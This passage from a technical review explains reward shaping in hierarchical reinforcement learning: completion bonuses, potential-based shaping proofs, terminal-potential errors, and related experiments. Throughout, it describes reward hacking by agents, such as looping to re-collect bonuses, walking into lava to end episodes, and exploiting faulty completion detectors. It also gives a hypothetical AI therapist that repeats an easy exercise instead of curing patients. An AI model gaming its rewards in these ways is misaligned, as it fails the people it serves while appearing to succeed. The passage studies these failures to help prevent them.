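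If a designer gives the halfway state a bonus of M/20 instead of −1, a policy that stays there earns M/20 at every step, while one that moves on earns M at the goal only after a long wait in the common state. Staying earns more whenever ε is below 1/19. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, staying earns 5 per step, compared with about 1.03 for always moving on. Under the original rewards, staying earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average, and always moving on earns about 0.97.

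Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers any reward function that mixes at least some fixed share of a state's value into its reward. However small the share, the best policy for the mixed reward stays in the halfway state once M is large enough and ε small enough. They proved this only for the three-state example, but they argue that other tasks should be vulnerable if the agent cannot return often to high-reward states and can easily return to states that are valuable only as steps on the way. Many hierarchical tasks have both features, because finishing the task ends the episode while finishing a subtask does not.

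This is consistent with the earlier result that the right pseudo-reward for an exit is the value of everything that follows it. That result assumed an estimate that stops at the exit, so the pseudo-reward stands in for the later rewards. If the estimate continues past the exit, the agent gets both the pseudo-reward and the later rewards, and it gets the pseudo-reward again each time it comes back.

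The bonus can also come from a learned reward function, without a designer writing it by hand. A common way to learn a reward function is to ask people which of two short stretches of behaviour they prefer. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose partly by where each stretch leads, the learned reward includes the value of the states at the end. In the extreme case, where people compare single steps from the same state, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. Their example is a hypothetical AI therapist for patients who compulsively wash their hands. A learned reward might favour sessions in which the patient resists washing for a minute. A cured patient needs no more sessions, so the therapist could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise and never making it longer.

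### Paying once per episode

The most direct way to remove the sum is to reward each subtask only once per episode. In the example with a discount factor of 0.99, a second round would then add no reward and would still delay the final reward, so the agent finishes at step 10.

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) studies subgoals that the agent can visit at most once per episode. It measures learning by the number of sweeps of value iteration, an algorithm that updates the value of every state in each sweep. In a four-by-four maze with a reward only at the goal, value iteration needed 8 sweeps to produce a policy that reached it, because the start was 8 steps away. Adding rewards at two one-way checkpoints reduced this to 3, the longest distance between checkpoints. But if several routes pass through different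 checkpoints, the agent may learn one that isn't the shortest. The paper also gives an example in which the agent can revisit a rewarded state and stays there permanently.

Zhai and colleagues compared one-time and repeatable rewards in Pac-Man, where the agent wins by eating all the food pellets before a ghost catches it. With rewards only for winning and losing, the agent won 0.6% of games after 1,000 training episodes. Adding a reward of 1 for each pellet, which can be eaten only once, raised this to 78%. When the agent also received 1 point for every step it survived, which it could collect repeatedly, it won 2.5%. After 2,500 episodes, it won 98.4% of games with the added pellet reward and 12.9% with both added rewards. The agent trained with both had learned to dodge the ghost but neglected the food.

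In Pac-Man, an eaten pellet disappears, so the board shows which rewards the agent has already collected. Many tasks have no such record. In the taxi variant, a passenger waiting at Red looks the same whether or not the agent has already received the pickup bonus. *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021) explains that when reward depends on history, the usual definition of a state's value no longer works. A learner that can't tell whether it has already received the bonus will settle on a single value between the two correct ones, so it may keep making pickups that no longer earn a reward.

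The designer can solve this by adding the record to the state. A yes-or-no entry for the pickup bonus doubles the number of states in the taxi task from 500 to 1,000. Each further bonus can double it again, so 22 bonuses could multiply it by about 4.2 million, although the agent may never reach most of the combinations.

Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, has 22 such bonuses. Each achievement, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond, gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes it in an episode. The agent also receives a reward of 0.1 when it gains health and an equal penalty when it loses health. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent without memory on this game and found that it used its inventory as a substitute record of what it had done. When they swapped the inventories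 between pairs of early and late observations, the late inventory lowered the value estimate for both observations in 89.1% of pairs. The inventory is an imperfect record because some achievements, such as waking up, leave nothing in it.

Once the agent had collected most of the bonuses, it had little reason to keep playing. Naderi and colleagues ran 10,000 test episodes, and 69% of them ended with the agent walking into lava. About three-fifths of those episodes ended without a diamond, so the agent often quit with a bonus still to earn. Lava ends the episode without a penalty, whereas hunger and thirst bring a series of small losses. Just before the agent entered the lava, its value estimate was negative in about 72% of cases. When the researchers added a 2-point penalty for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often. This suggests that the agent had been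 ending episodes to avoid later losses, and it is better evidence for that than the value estimates are.

Strictly limiting a subtask to one reward also fails when the task requires repetition, as when a taxi has two passengers to collect. The designer then has to decide which completions count as the same. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) uses a softer rule, under which a household agent earns less and less for similar actions, so cleaning a clean table again soon stops being worthwhile. An evaluator judges similarity from the action, its objects and its effects, and cleaning two different surfaces does not count as repetition. In the example with a subtask reward every four steps, halving each successive reward would be enough to make repetition not worthwhile, because the second completion would add about 0.46, less than the 0.71 that the agent loses by delaying the final reward.

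None of these limits on repeated bonuses changes the incentive to exit early, since the earlier comparison of a hollow exit with true completion already assumed a single bonus. Giving the bonus only once can even make the early exit harder to correct, because a policy that has already collected it through a hollow exit earns no bonus for going back to complete the subtask properly.

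## Potential-based pseudo-rewards: the proofs and their limits

Paying a bonus only once per episode requires a record of what the agent has already earned. Potential-based shaping needs no such record, because the agent loses the bonus again when it undoes its progress. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and a move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

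Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a potential-based pseudo-reward to a task does not change which policies are optimal.

In the taxi variant that rewarded endless pickups, let the potential be 10 while the passenger is on board and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Pickup still earns an extra 10 points, so the agent can learn that picking up the passenger is useful before it has ever made a delivery. But setting the passenger down at Red loses 10 points, so a round of Pickup and Putdown totals −2, the same as without any bonus. The Putdown at Blue also loses 10 points, so the full trip keeps its original value of 10 + 20 − 10 − 9 = 11.

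### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose a run visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives in a state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The two terms carry the same power of γ, so they cancel. After n steps, only the two ends of the sum remain:

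γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The first of these terms shrinks to zero if γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded, and the run never stops. The shaped return is then the original return minus Φ(s₀). A policy can't influence its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves their ranking. This also holds when the environment is random, because the intermediate terms cancel in the same way on every run. Language-model training methods that pay the difference between adjacent step scores use a similar cancellation.

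Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, points out that the guarantee also covers nearly optimal policies. A policy that falls 2 points short of the best in the shaped task also falls 2 points short in the original. Klassen also gives the ideal potential, which is each state's value under the best policy. With this potential, the best action in any state has a shaped value of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. A designer rarely knows these values but can try to approximate them.

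One of the test problems from the 1999 paper, which Klassen describes, is a grid where the agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. If t is the estimated number of steps for going directly to the goal and n is the number of subgoals achieved so far, the potential is

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

Collecting a flag raises the potential by t/5, which is a completion bonus for a subtask. The agent cannot earn this bonus twice for the same flag, because the state includes the flags already collected. If the agent could drop a flag, it would lose the t/5.

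Wiewiora (2003) proved that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect on a Q-learning agent as adding the potentials to its initial value estimates. The potential therefore works like a first guess, which the agent can correct with experience. An ordinary completion bonus is a lasting part of the reward, so with experience the agent only learns to collect it more reliably.

### Closed loops

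Klassen illustrates the problem of loops with four positions in a row leading to a goal, a simplification of a bicycle simulation in which the agent learned to ride in circles. Each move has a reward of −1, without discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the agent can repeat them forever. If the designer instead gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the step forward still earns 2 points but the step back loses 4. The two steps together then lose 2 points, as they did in the original task.

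In general, a loop of k steps that begins and ends in state s has a shaping total of

(γᵏ − 1)Φ(s)

Without discounting, potential-based shaping leaves the total reward of a loop unchanged. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) identifies this property as the original motivation for the method.

With discounting, the total shaping reward for a loop that starts and ends at s is negative if Φ(s) is positive, and positive if Φ(s) is negative. The agent gains nothing overall from a positive total, because the loop delays the shaping rewards for the rest of the run and reduces them by the same amount. For example, with γ = 0.9 and Φ(s) = −10, a two-step loop earns 1.9 points of shaping. The shaping rewards for the rest of the run add up to 10 points without the loop, but the two-step delay reduces them to 8.1, a loss of 1.9.

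### What necessity means

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an extra reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state, but no potential can produce it, then there is some choice of transition probabilities and original rewards for which every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is suboptimal without it.

Even given the converse, a bonus that is not potential-based can be harmless in some tasks. For example, the earlier bonus of 1 point every four steps would leave the best policy unchanged with a discount factor of 0.99 and a final reward of 30. A designer who knows the task well enough can check whether a bonus changes the best policy. The potential form matters when the designer wants a guarantee without knowing how the environment works.

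### The potential left over at the end

The cancellation leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which vanishes only if the run continues for ever. Most training runs stop. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when they do:

shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The start state is the same for every policy, but the final state sₙ depends on the agent's actions, so the leftover term rewards the agent for stopping in one state instead of another.

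Grześ gives an example with two exits, both one step from a state with a potential of 0:

| Exit | True reward | Potential | Shaped reward | Shaped reward at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000γ | 990 |
| g₂ | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ | 109.9 |

The agent should choose g₂, but it prefers g₁ whenever 1,000γ > 100 + 10γ, or γ > 10/99 (about 0.10). Almost every practical discount factor is higher than that.

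This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the sum never stops. If the agent stayed in g₁ forever at γ = 0.99, each further step would give a shaping reward of 990 − 1,000 = −10. Discounted back to the start, these losses add up to −990 and cancel the gain exactly. A program that resets the environment when the agent reaches g₁ leaves out these losses, so the agent keeps the gain.

Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero, but this only moves the problem back one step, because the sum then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state. Setting the potential of the final state to zero and keeping the last shaping reward solves the problem. That reward becomes −Φ(sₙ₋₁), which cancels the potential the agent has accumulated. In the example, both exits then have a shaping reward of 0, and the agent chooses g₂ for its 100 points.

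The rule applies wherever an episode ends, including at a time limit. If a 200-step limit ends an episode while the passenger is still in the taxi, the agent keeps 10 points unless the program subtracts them. A state where one episode ends can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

A leftover is harmless if it is the same for every policy. In Klassen's row of positions, the goal has a potential of 9. Because the goal is the only place to stop and there is no discounting, every run that finishes gains the same 9 points. A leftover that differs between policies acts as a bonus. Suppose the potential rises to 10 when the agent first completes a subtask, stays there, and is not reset to zero at the end. Without discounting, every run that completes the subtask gains 10 points in total, however often it repeats the subtask. This is the once-per-episode bonus from the previous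 section.

### When every exit ends the sum

When a low-level policy learns from segment values, which count reward only until the current goal is finished, every exit is a terminal state. Shaping is guaranteed to leave the subtask's best policy unchanged only if the potential is zero at all of these exits.

Potential-based shaping therefore cannot supply the completion reward. Suppose Get ends when the passenger is on board, and having the passenger on board has a potential of 10. That potential applies only in an exit state, where the rule replaces it with zero, so the bonus disappears. Shaping can help a low-level policy find an exit sooner, but the unshaped rewards have to determine which exit is best.

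The zero rule also preserves mistakes in those rewards. In Dietterich's two-room maze, both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, so it is −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower. The robot again starts three moves from the upper door and two from the lower, so its starting potential is −5. The zero rule replaces the potential at both doors with 0, so leaving through either one gains 5 points. The upper door is then worth −3 + 5 = 2 and the lower door −2 + 5 = 3, so the robot still takes the lower door, even though that makes its route to the goal longer.

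If the designer keeps the potentials of −2 and −6 at the doors, the upper door is worth −3 + 5 − 2 = 0 and the lower door −2 + 5 − 6 = −3, so the robot now takes the upper door, which is the better one. The leftover term has the same effect as the exit values that Dietterich recommended, but only because it changes the subtask's optimum. With a poor potential, the same term would produce Grześ's two-exit error.

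Setting the potential to zero at exits causes a different problem if the low-level estimate continues into the next subtask. In one version of the maze, the robot steps back and forth through the upper door and loses 2 points per round. One side of the door is two moves from the goal and the other is three. If each crossing counts as an exit with potential zero, the robot gains 0 − (−2) = 2 points of shaping when it leaves the nearer side and 3 when it leaves the farther side. Each round is now worth 5 − 2 = 3 points, so the robot has a reason to repeat it. The potential should be zero only where the learner stops adding up rewards.

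### When the subtask changes

The potentials cancel only if the program subtracts the same potential when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent arrived. This is easy to get wrong if the potential depends on the active subtask, for instance by measuring progress towards completing it.

Write Φ(s, g) for the potential of state s while subtask g is active. If the active subtask changes from g to g′ as the agent moves from s to s′, the correct shaping reward is

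γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

The first term uses both the new state and the new subtask. The pair of state and subtask then replaces the state in the original proof, and the sum telescopes as before.

A program might instead keep the old subtask in both terms:

γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

While the subtask stays the same, the two formulas agree. At a switch, however, the program adds Φ(s′, g) on arrival and subtracts Φ(s′, g′) on departure. If the switch happens at step k, it leaves

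γᵏ[Φ(sₖ, old subtask) − Φ(sₖ, new subtask)]

in the return. A subtask that has just ended in success usually has a high progress score, and one that has just begun usually has a low score. The difference is then a completion bonus, even though the designer never wrote one.

In the taxi task, let the potential for Get be 10 when the passenger is on board and 0 otherwise, and let the potential for Put be 10 when the passenger is at the destination and 0 otherwise. The taxi and passenger are at Red, the destination is Blue, and there is no discounting. If both terms use the old subtask's potential, Pickup earns a shaping reward of 10. The active subtask then changes to Put, the taxi sets the passenger down at Red for a shaping reward of 0, and the parent calls Get again. Each round earns 10 − 2 = 8 points, the same as with the plain pickup bonus. With the correct formula, both shaping rewards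 are 0 and each round loses 2 points.

With these potentials, the correct formula does not reward the pickup, because the potential is 0 both before and after Get finishes. To fix this, the designer can give Put a starting potential of 10, so that progress made in Get carries over. Pickup then earns 10 points, and setting the passenger down at Red loses them. The flag potential works the same way, since it counts all the subgoals achieved so far.

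### A faulty proof for language-model planners

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses potentials that depend on the subtask. A language model writes a list of subtasks and scores the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1, while a low-level policy chooses the actions. When the current subtask passes a completion test, the agent moves on to the next. The language model revises the list at fixed intervals and can also revise it when a subtask takes too long.

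Their Proposition 4.1 states that shaping with any bounded potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever rule selects the subtasks. But the formula in the proposition is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), which uses the old subtask in both terms. In the proof, they describe the sum as telescoping, which is true only if the subtask never changes or the potential doesn't depend on it. Algorithm 1 has the same fault because it calculates the shaping reward with the current subtask before it tests for completion and moves to the next one. One step later, it subtracts the new subtask's potential.

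Within a single plan, the algorithm only moves forward, so the agent can collect each switching bonus only once. Replanning can reissue an earlier subtask, which lets the agent collect that bonus again. Longer plans also contain more switches. On 20 small grid tasks, plans from the language model Qwen-2.5 (14 billion parameters) averaged 8 subtasks, compared with about 3.6 in human-written plans.

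Hounwanou and colleagues checked the proposition numerically on a three-state task. "Forward" takes the agent from the first state to the second and then to the third, where the task ends with a reward of 1. "Stay" has a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the first state. They tried four sets of potentials with γ = 0.9, and the best policy always went straight to the end. But the task has no subtasks, so the check could not reveal an error that occurs only when the subtask changes.

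Adding two subtasks to the same task shows that the proposition is false as stated. Suppose the planner sets the second state as the target when the agent is in the first, and the third when it is in the second. Each subtask has a progress score of 1 in its target state and 0 elsewhere. With the published formula, going straight to the end is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.61. Moving back and forth between the first two states forever earns 0.9 on each forward step and −0.1 on each return, which is worth about 4.26. In the original task, the first policy is worth 0.9 and the second about −0.47.

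Grześ's leftover term also appears in the numerical check. When every state has a potential of 1, subtracting the starting potential should reduce the best value from 0.9 to −0.1, but Hounwanou and colleagues report 0.71. The difference of 0.81 is the discounted potential of the final state. This term did not change the best policy in their four cases, but a potential of −2 in the final state and 0 elsewhere would have. Finishing would then be worth 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72, less than moving back and forth forever.

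Both errors are easy to correct. The program should use the new subtask in the first term and set the potential to zero when the episode ends. Then, as the paper intended, wrong scores from the language model in any state would not change the best policy for the whole task, though they could still slow learning.

Hounwanou and colleagues also trained agents on DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They switched shaping off because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware, so the results don't show whether shaping helps or hurts. The agent with the planner succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary agent without one. Each agent had only three training runs, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The runs were also short, at 30,000 steps each, when the task normally requires roughly 500,000.

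The planner's agent completed no subtasks in any of the three runs. Its completion test matched wording such as "unlock the door", but the language model wrote instructions like "Move down to reach the wall". These never matched, so the agent stayed on the first subtask for whole episodes. This is the reverse of an early exit, because the completion test was so narrow that no behaviour could satisfy it.

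### Potentials that change during learning

A progress score may also change because the program that produces it is still learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this does not alter the best policy if the program records each potential at the moment the agent enters the state. The shaping reward is then

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. When the agent leaves s, the program subtracts the number it recorded on arrival, even if it would now give the state a different score. The sum therefore collapses as it does with fixed potentials, and the rule about the final state still applies.

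Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each move earned a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earned 100. One group of agents received a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time they entered a state. Another group received random potentials that tended to be higher farther from the goal, which encouraged them to walk away from it. The potentials kept changing in both groups, but the agents still learned the 41-step route in experiments of 1,000 episodes, repeated 100 times. They took longer to learn it than agents without shaping, as expected with potentials that contained no useful information.

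Hounwanou and colleagues estimated that their shaping would need about two language-model calls per step, one for each term. With the corrected formula, the program could score each new state once, for the subtask that will be active there, and store the score for the next step. This would roughly halve the calls and ensure that each state has the same score on arrival and departure.

When several agents learn at once, the guarantee is weaker: shaping leaves unchanged only the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which two agents can take a safe reward of 5 or try to coordinate, which earns 10 if their actions match and loses 10 if they don't. Agents without shaping learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. Agents with random potentials learned it more often, and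 none settled on a policy that was not an equilibrium of the original game. The potentials changed how the agents explored, which changed the equilibrium they reached. Grześ adds that if such a game ends after two steps with non-zero potentials, shaping can create an equilibrium that the original game lacks.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to extend the guarantee to any reward by learning a changing potential whose shaping rewards match a given bonus on average. If this worked, a designer could automatically convert a completion bonus into a safe one. But Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a flaw in the method, in theory and in experiments, and proposed an alternative.

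### A faulty bonus underneath

Gao and Toni added shaping to MAXQ-0, the simpler of Dietterich's learning algorithms, in *Potential Based Reward Shaping for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2015). They proved that the combined algorithm, PBRS-MAXQ-0, converges under certain conditions. In their experiments, it learned significantly faster than MAXQ-0 when the potentials came from good rules of thumb, and it could still converge when the rules were misleading. The test problem was the taxi task with the fickle passenger, according to Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024).

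These results support using shaping to speed up a hierarchical learner. They are not evidence that shaping repairs a bad completion reward, because MAXQ-0 is the version of the algorithm for hierarchies whose pseudo-rewards are all zero. Convergence doesn't rule out an exploit either, since MAXQ-Q converges to the loop in the two-room maze.

The theorem preserves the optimal policy of whatever reward the designer starts with. If that reward already includes a plain 10-point bonus for each pickup, the round of Pickup and Putdown still earns 8 points after the designer adds a potential. To remove the loop, the designer has to replace the plain bonus with a potential.

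Even a perfect measure of progress may not prevent an early exit. In the earlier Navigate(Blue) example, where any named square counted as success, driving to Blue was worth 5 points and stopping at Red was worth 8. Stopping at Red still scores higher if we add a potential equal to minus the distance to Blue, with zero at every exit as Grześ's rule requires. The taxi starts with a potential of −5, and the two moves to Red take it to a distance of 6 and then 7 from Blue. The first move loses a point of shaping. The second ends the subtask, so the potential goes from −6 to 0 instead of −7, and the taxi gains 6 points. Its shaping rewards add up to 5, the same as for driving to Blue, so stopping at Red is now worth 13 points and driving to Blue is worth 10.

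If the exits kept their potentials, driving to Blue would be worth 10 points and stopping at Red 6, but only because the faulty completion reward would have been replaced with one that distinguishes Blue from Red. As long as the exits have zero potential, the strength of the shaping doesn't change the taxi's choice. If the designer multiplies every potential by 100, stopping at Red is worth 508 points and driving to Blue 505, so the taxi still stops at Red.

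## Experiments with exit conditions set by the designer

Several research groups have kept the subtasks and their exit conditions fixed and varied only the reward for finishing, which potential-based shaping does not change. In most of these experiments, low-level policies did badly because they completed the subtask in a way that didn't suit the larger task. The clearest exploitation occurred when a detector rewarded the agent for subtasks it had not finished.

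### Learning what each exit is worth

In *Bayesian Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Cao and Ray (2012) had a MAXQ agent learn its own pseudo-rewards. The value of what follows an exit is unknown at the start, so the agent keeps a probability distribution over that value for each exit.

When a subtask ends, the program adds up the discounted reward that arrived after the exit of each child subtask that the subtask called. To each child's sum, it adds the current pseudo-reward for the parent's own exit, which stands for everything that happens after the parent stops. The total is one observation of what the child's exit is worth. The program updates the distribution from a window of recent observations, since early ones reflect poor policies. It then draws a random value from the distribution and uses it as the pseudo-reward until the next update.

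In Dietterich's two-room maze, a robot that leaves by the upper door and walks straight to the goal produces an observation of −2. Early in training, the robot might wander for 30 moves and produce −30, which makes the lower door look better even though its true value is −6. If the program kept only a running estimate, the robot might stop using the upper door and never correct the mistake. Random draws sometimes give an exit of uncertain value a high pseudo-reward, so the robot tries it again.

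Cao and Ray tested this on two tasks. In a modified taxi task, the taxi could set the passenger down at any of the four named squares, and delivery brought no extra reward, so Navigate needed a pseudo-reward to mark the right square. The second was a maze of hallways and intersections with 4,320 states and unreliable movement. In both tasks, agents with zero pseudo-rewards did worse than agents with good hand-set ones. The agent that learned its pseudo-rewards as uncertain quantities did as well as those with hand-set values, and often learned faster. An agent that learned them as ordinary running estimates did about as well as a recursively optimal policy in the taxi task but failed to converge in the maze.

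A learner that estimated exit values directly, using a third term like Marthi and colleagues' E, also found good policies, but more slowly. Cao and Ray suggest that it was doing unnecessary work, because a subtask can choose the best exit without an exact value for it, as long as the value is high enough. However, their own Bayesian learner requires a lot of computation. In a separate taxi test with fixed pseudo-rewards, it took 205 seconds to run 500 episodes, while plain MAXQ took about 2 seconds.

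Cao and Ray also state that wrong pseudo-rewards can keep the agent from converging. Dietterich's proof doesn't rule this out when pseudo-rewards change during training, because it assumes they stay fixed. Each change alters the problem the subtask must solve, and the new policy then changes the next estimates. The failure in the hallway maze is evidence that changing pseudo-rewards can prevent convergence, but Cao and Ray offer no proof that fixed ones can.

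These experiments show policies choosing poor exits rather than exploiting pseudo-rewards. When all pseudo-rewards are zero, the policy has no bonus to collect and takes the exit it can reach with the least loss of reward. The published curves show the average reward per episode, so readers can't tell from them which exits the policies took, and Cao and Ray do not say how many runs the curves represent.

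### Finishing a skill without preparing for the next

A robot can complete one subtask correctly but make the next one impossible. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in simulated furniture assembly. A robot arm had to attach four legs to a table or put together a chair in four steps. Each step had its own policy, and the simulator reported when two parts were joined. A policy could join its part properly but knock the remaining parts out of place.

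Lee and colleagues first trained each policy separately, with the parts within 2 cm and 3 degrees of their standard positions. An earlier method, policy sequencing, then retrains each policy on the states in which the previous one ends. The range of states can become unmanageably large, because a policy that succeeds from more starting states also tends to finish in more end states, and the next policy has to succeed from all of those.

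Their method, T-STAR, also changes where each policy finishes. It trains a neural network D to give a score of 1 to states from which the next skill has succeeded and 0 to states where the current skill has ended. The network minimises

average of (D(s) − 1)² over good starting states + average of D(s)² over end states

If a state s has probability p(s) among the good starting states and q(s) among the end states, the best score is

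D(s) = p(s) / (p(s) + q(s))

A layout that is four times as common among good starting states as among end states scores 0.8, and one from which the next skill has never succeeded scores 0. The policy receives an extra reward proportional to this score, but only after it completes its own subtask, so it can't earn the reward by keeping the parts tidy without attaching any.

Lee and colleagues compared T-STAR with policy sequencing over five random seeds, using 200 test episodes:

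| Task and measure | Policy sequencing | T-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Table: average share of steps completed | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Table: all four steps completed | 59% | 87% |
| Chair: average share of steps completed | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Chair: all four steps completed | 0% | 56% |

The two methods used the same settings apart from the extra reward, so the comparison is good evidence that the reward helps. The exact numbers are less reliable, because training was unstable and Lee and colleagues reported the best version of each policy from its training run. The two chair results for policy sequencing also can't describe the same episodes, since an average above 0.75 is possible only if some episodes completed all four steps.

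They also plotted 300 end states of the third chair skill at several points in training. The end states spread out under policy sequencing but drew closer together under T-STAR. The robot did attach the parts in both cases, and it gained nothing from the wider spread. As in the two-door maze, the completion test did not distinguish good end states from bad ones.

In *Sequential Dexterity*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned whether it is enough for each skill to prepare for the next one. They trained a robot hand to find a toy block, turn it, grasp it and insert it into a structure. How the hand turns the block affects the insertion two steps later, but T-STAR adjusts each skill only to the next one.

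Chen and colleagues therefore trained a function to predict how much reward a skill will earn from its starting situation. The function takes the last ten steps of the previous skill as input, because a single state doesn't show how fast the block is moving. They added this prediction to the previous skill's reward and retrained that skill. They then trained a new prediction function for the retrained skill and repeated the process back to the start of the chain. The reward for grasping could stay as simple as "the block has been lifted", since the added prediction was higher for grips that suited the insertion. Chen and colleagues report that this made the whole chain more successful, and that the system worked on a real robot after training only in simulation.

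*Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) similarly objects to matching neighbouring skills, because small deviations build up along the chain until a later skill fails. It uses a separate policy to choose end states by their estimated value for all the remaining skills. *Auxiliary Reward Generation with Transition Distance Representation Learning* (2024) still focuses on the next skill but replaces T-STAR's score with a learned distance to that skill's typical starting states. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) instead redefines the subtasks so that the skills fit together without further training.

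### Keeping the main task's reward

T-STAR adjusts the reward at the end of a subtask. The reward-respecting subtasks of Sutton and colleagues also count the main task's rewards on the way there. Their stopping value starts from an estimate of the state's value, written as a weighted sum of features:

v(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

The subtask for feature i replaces the weight wᵢ with a larger bonus weight bᵢ. Stopping in state s is then worth

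zᵢ(s) = v(s) + (bᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s)

The second term is the bonus, which is zero wherever the feature is absent. A low-value state is still a poor place to stop unless the bonus is large.

In the earlier example, the agent loses a point for each step in the field before the doorway and earns 1 for reaching a goal in the next room. The discount factor is 0.99. Every square has its own feature, so the stopping value at the doorway equals its bonus weight. The doorway is six moves from the goal and its true value is about 0.95, so a weight of 1 overvalues it only slightly.

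A much larger weight would make the shortcut through the field worthwhile. The way around takes 12 steps and is worth 0.99¹¹z, where z is the stopping value at the doorway. A 6-step shortcut with its second to fifth steps in the field would be worth 0.99⁵z − 3.90, which is more than the way around once z exceeds about 70.

Sutton and colleagues tried bonus weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. With a weight of 1, the option went around the field, and with 100 it took the shortest path through it. A weight of 10 gave intermediate behaviour but still made planning faster than the shortest-path option did. With a weight of 0.1, planning was fastest at first but later fell behind. Counting the main task's rewards therefore protects against bad shortcuts only while the bonus is moderate compared with those rewards.

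Even with a weight of 1, the option turned back from squares just beyond the doorway to collect the stopping value instead of continuing to the goal. This resembles Dietterich's loop between two rooms, but it did no harm here because the planning program predicts only the main task's rewards for each option, so it gains nothing from choosing one that turns back.

A larger test used four rooms, where moves went in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options. Planning without options started slowly but ended slightly ahead of the others, a difference that Sutton and colleagues think may not be meaningful. They averaged their learning curves over 100 runs in the two-room task and 30 in the four-room task. The shortest-path options reached the doorways they aimed for, so the comparison shows the disadvantage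 of ignoring rewards along the way, not a policy exploiting its completion test.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) argues instead for learning options without the task's reward, because methods that build options from that reward have nothing to learn from at first when rewards are rare. Its system, Wayfarer, learns options this way and uses the task's reward only to decide when to call them. The objection to using the task's reward is weaker for reward-respecting subtasks, because their bonus gives the policy something to learn from even while all of the main task's value estimates are zero. Wayfarer's progress can also stall early in games that require continual exploration.

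### Detectors that accept unfinished subtasks

In the experiments above, the simulator detected exactly when a subtask was complete. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the completion test makes mistakes. A false positive rewards behaviour that hasn't fulfilled an instruction, and a false negative fails to reward behaviour that has.

Huang and colleagues' most controlled experiment used *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and collects keys. The agent had to follow a list of instructions to leave through a particular door. The researchers read the agent's position directly from the game, which let them build one perfect detector and two with known faults. One faulty detector gave small rewards for coming within a certain distance of the target. The other rewarded the agent for later instructions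 even if it had skipped earlier ones.

All four agents below also received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The learning score is the area under the curve of total reward during training, so agents that learn quickly score higher.

| Detector | Reached the exit | Learning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0.608 |
| Accepts nearby positions | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Ignores the order of instructions | 16.7% | 0.051 |

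Agents trained with either faulty detector had lower learning scores than agents trained with no detector, and the differences were statistically significant. Maps of the agents' movements show why. The detector that accepted nearby positions sometimes rewarded an agent for falling off a cliff close to the target, and its agents visited such dead ends more often. With the detector that ignored the order of instructions, the agent kept going to the door to earn the reward for the last instruction, although it had no key.

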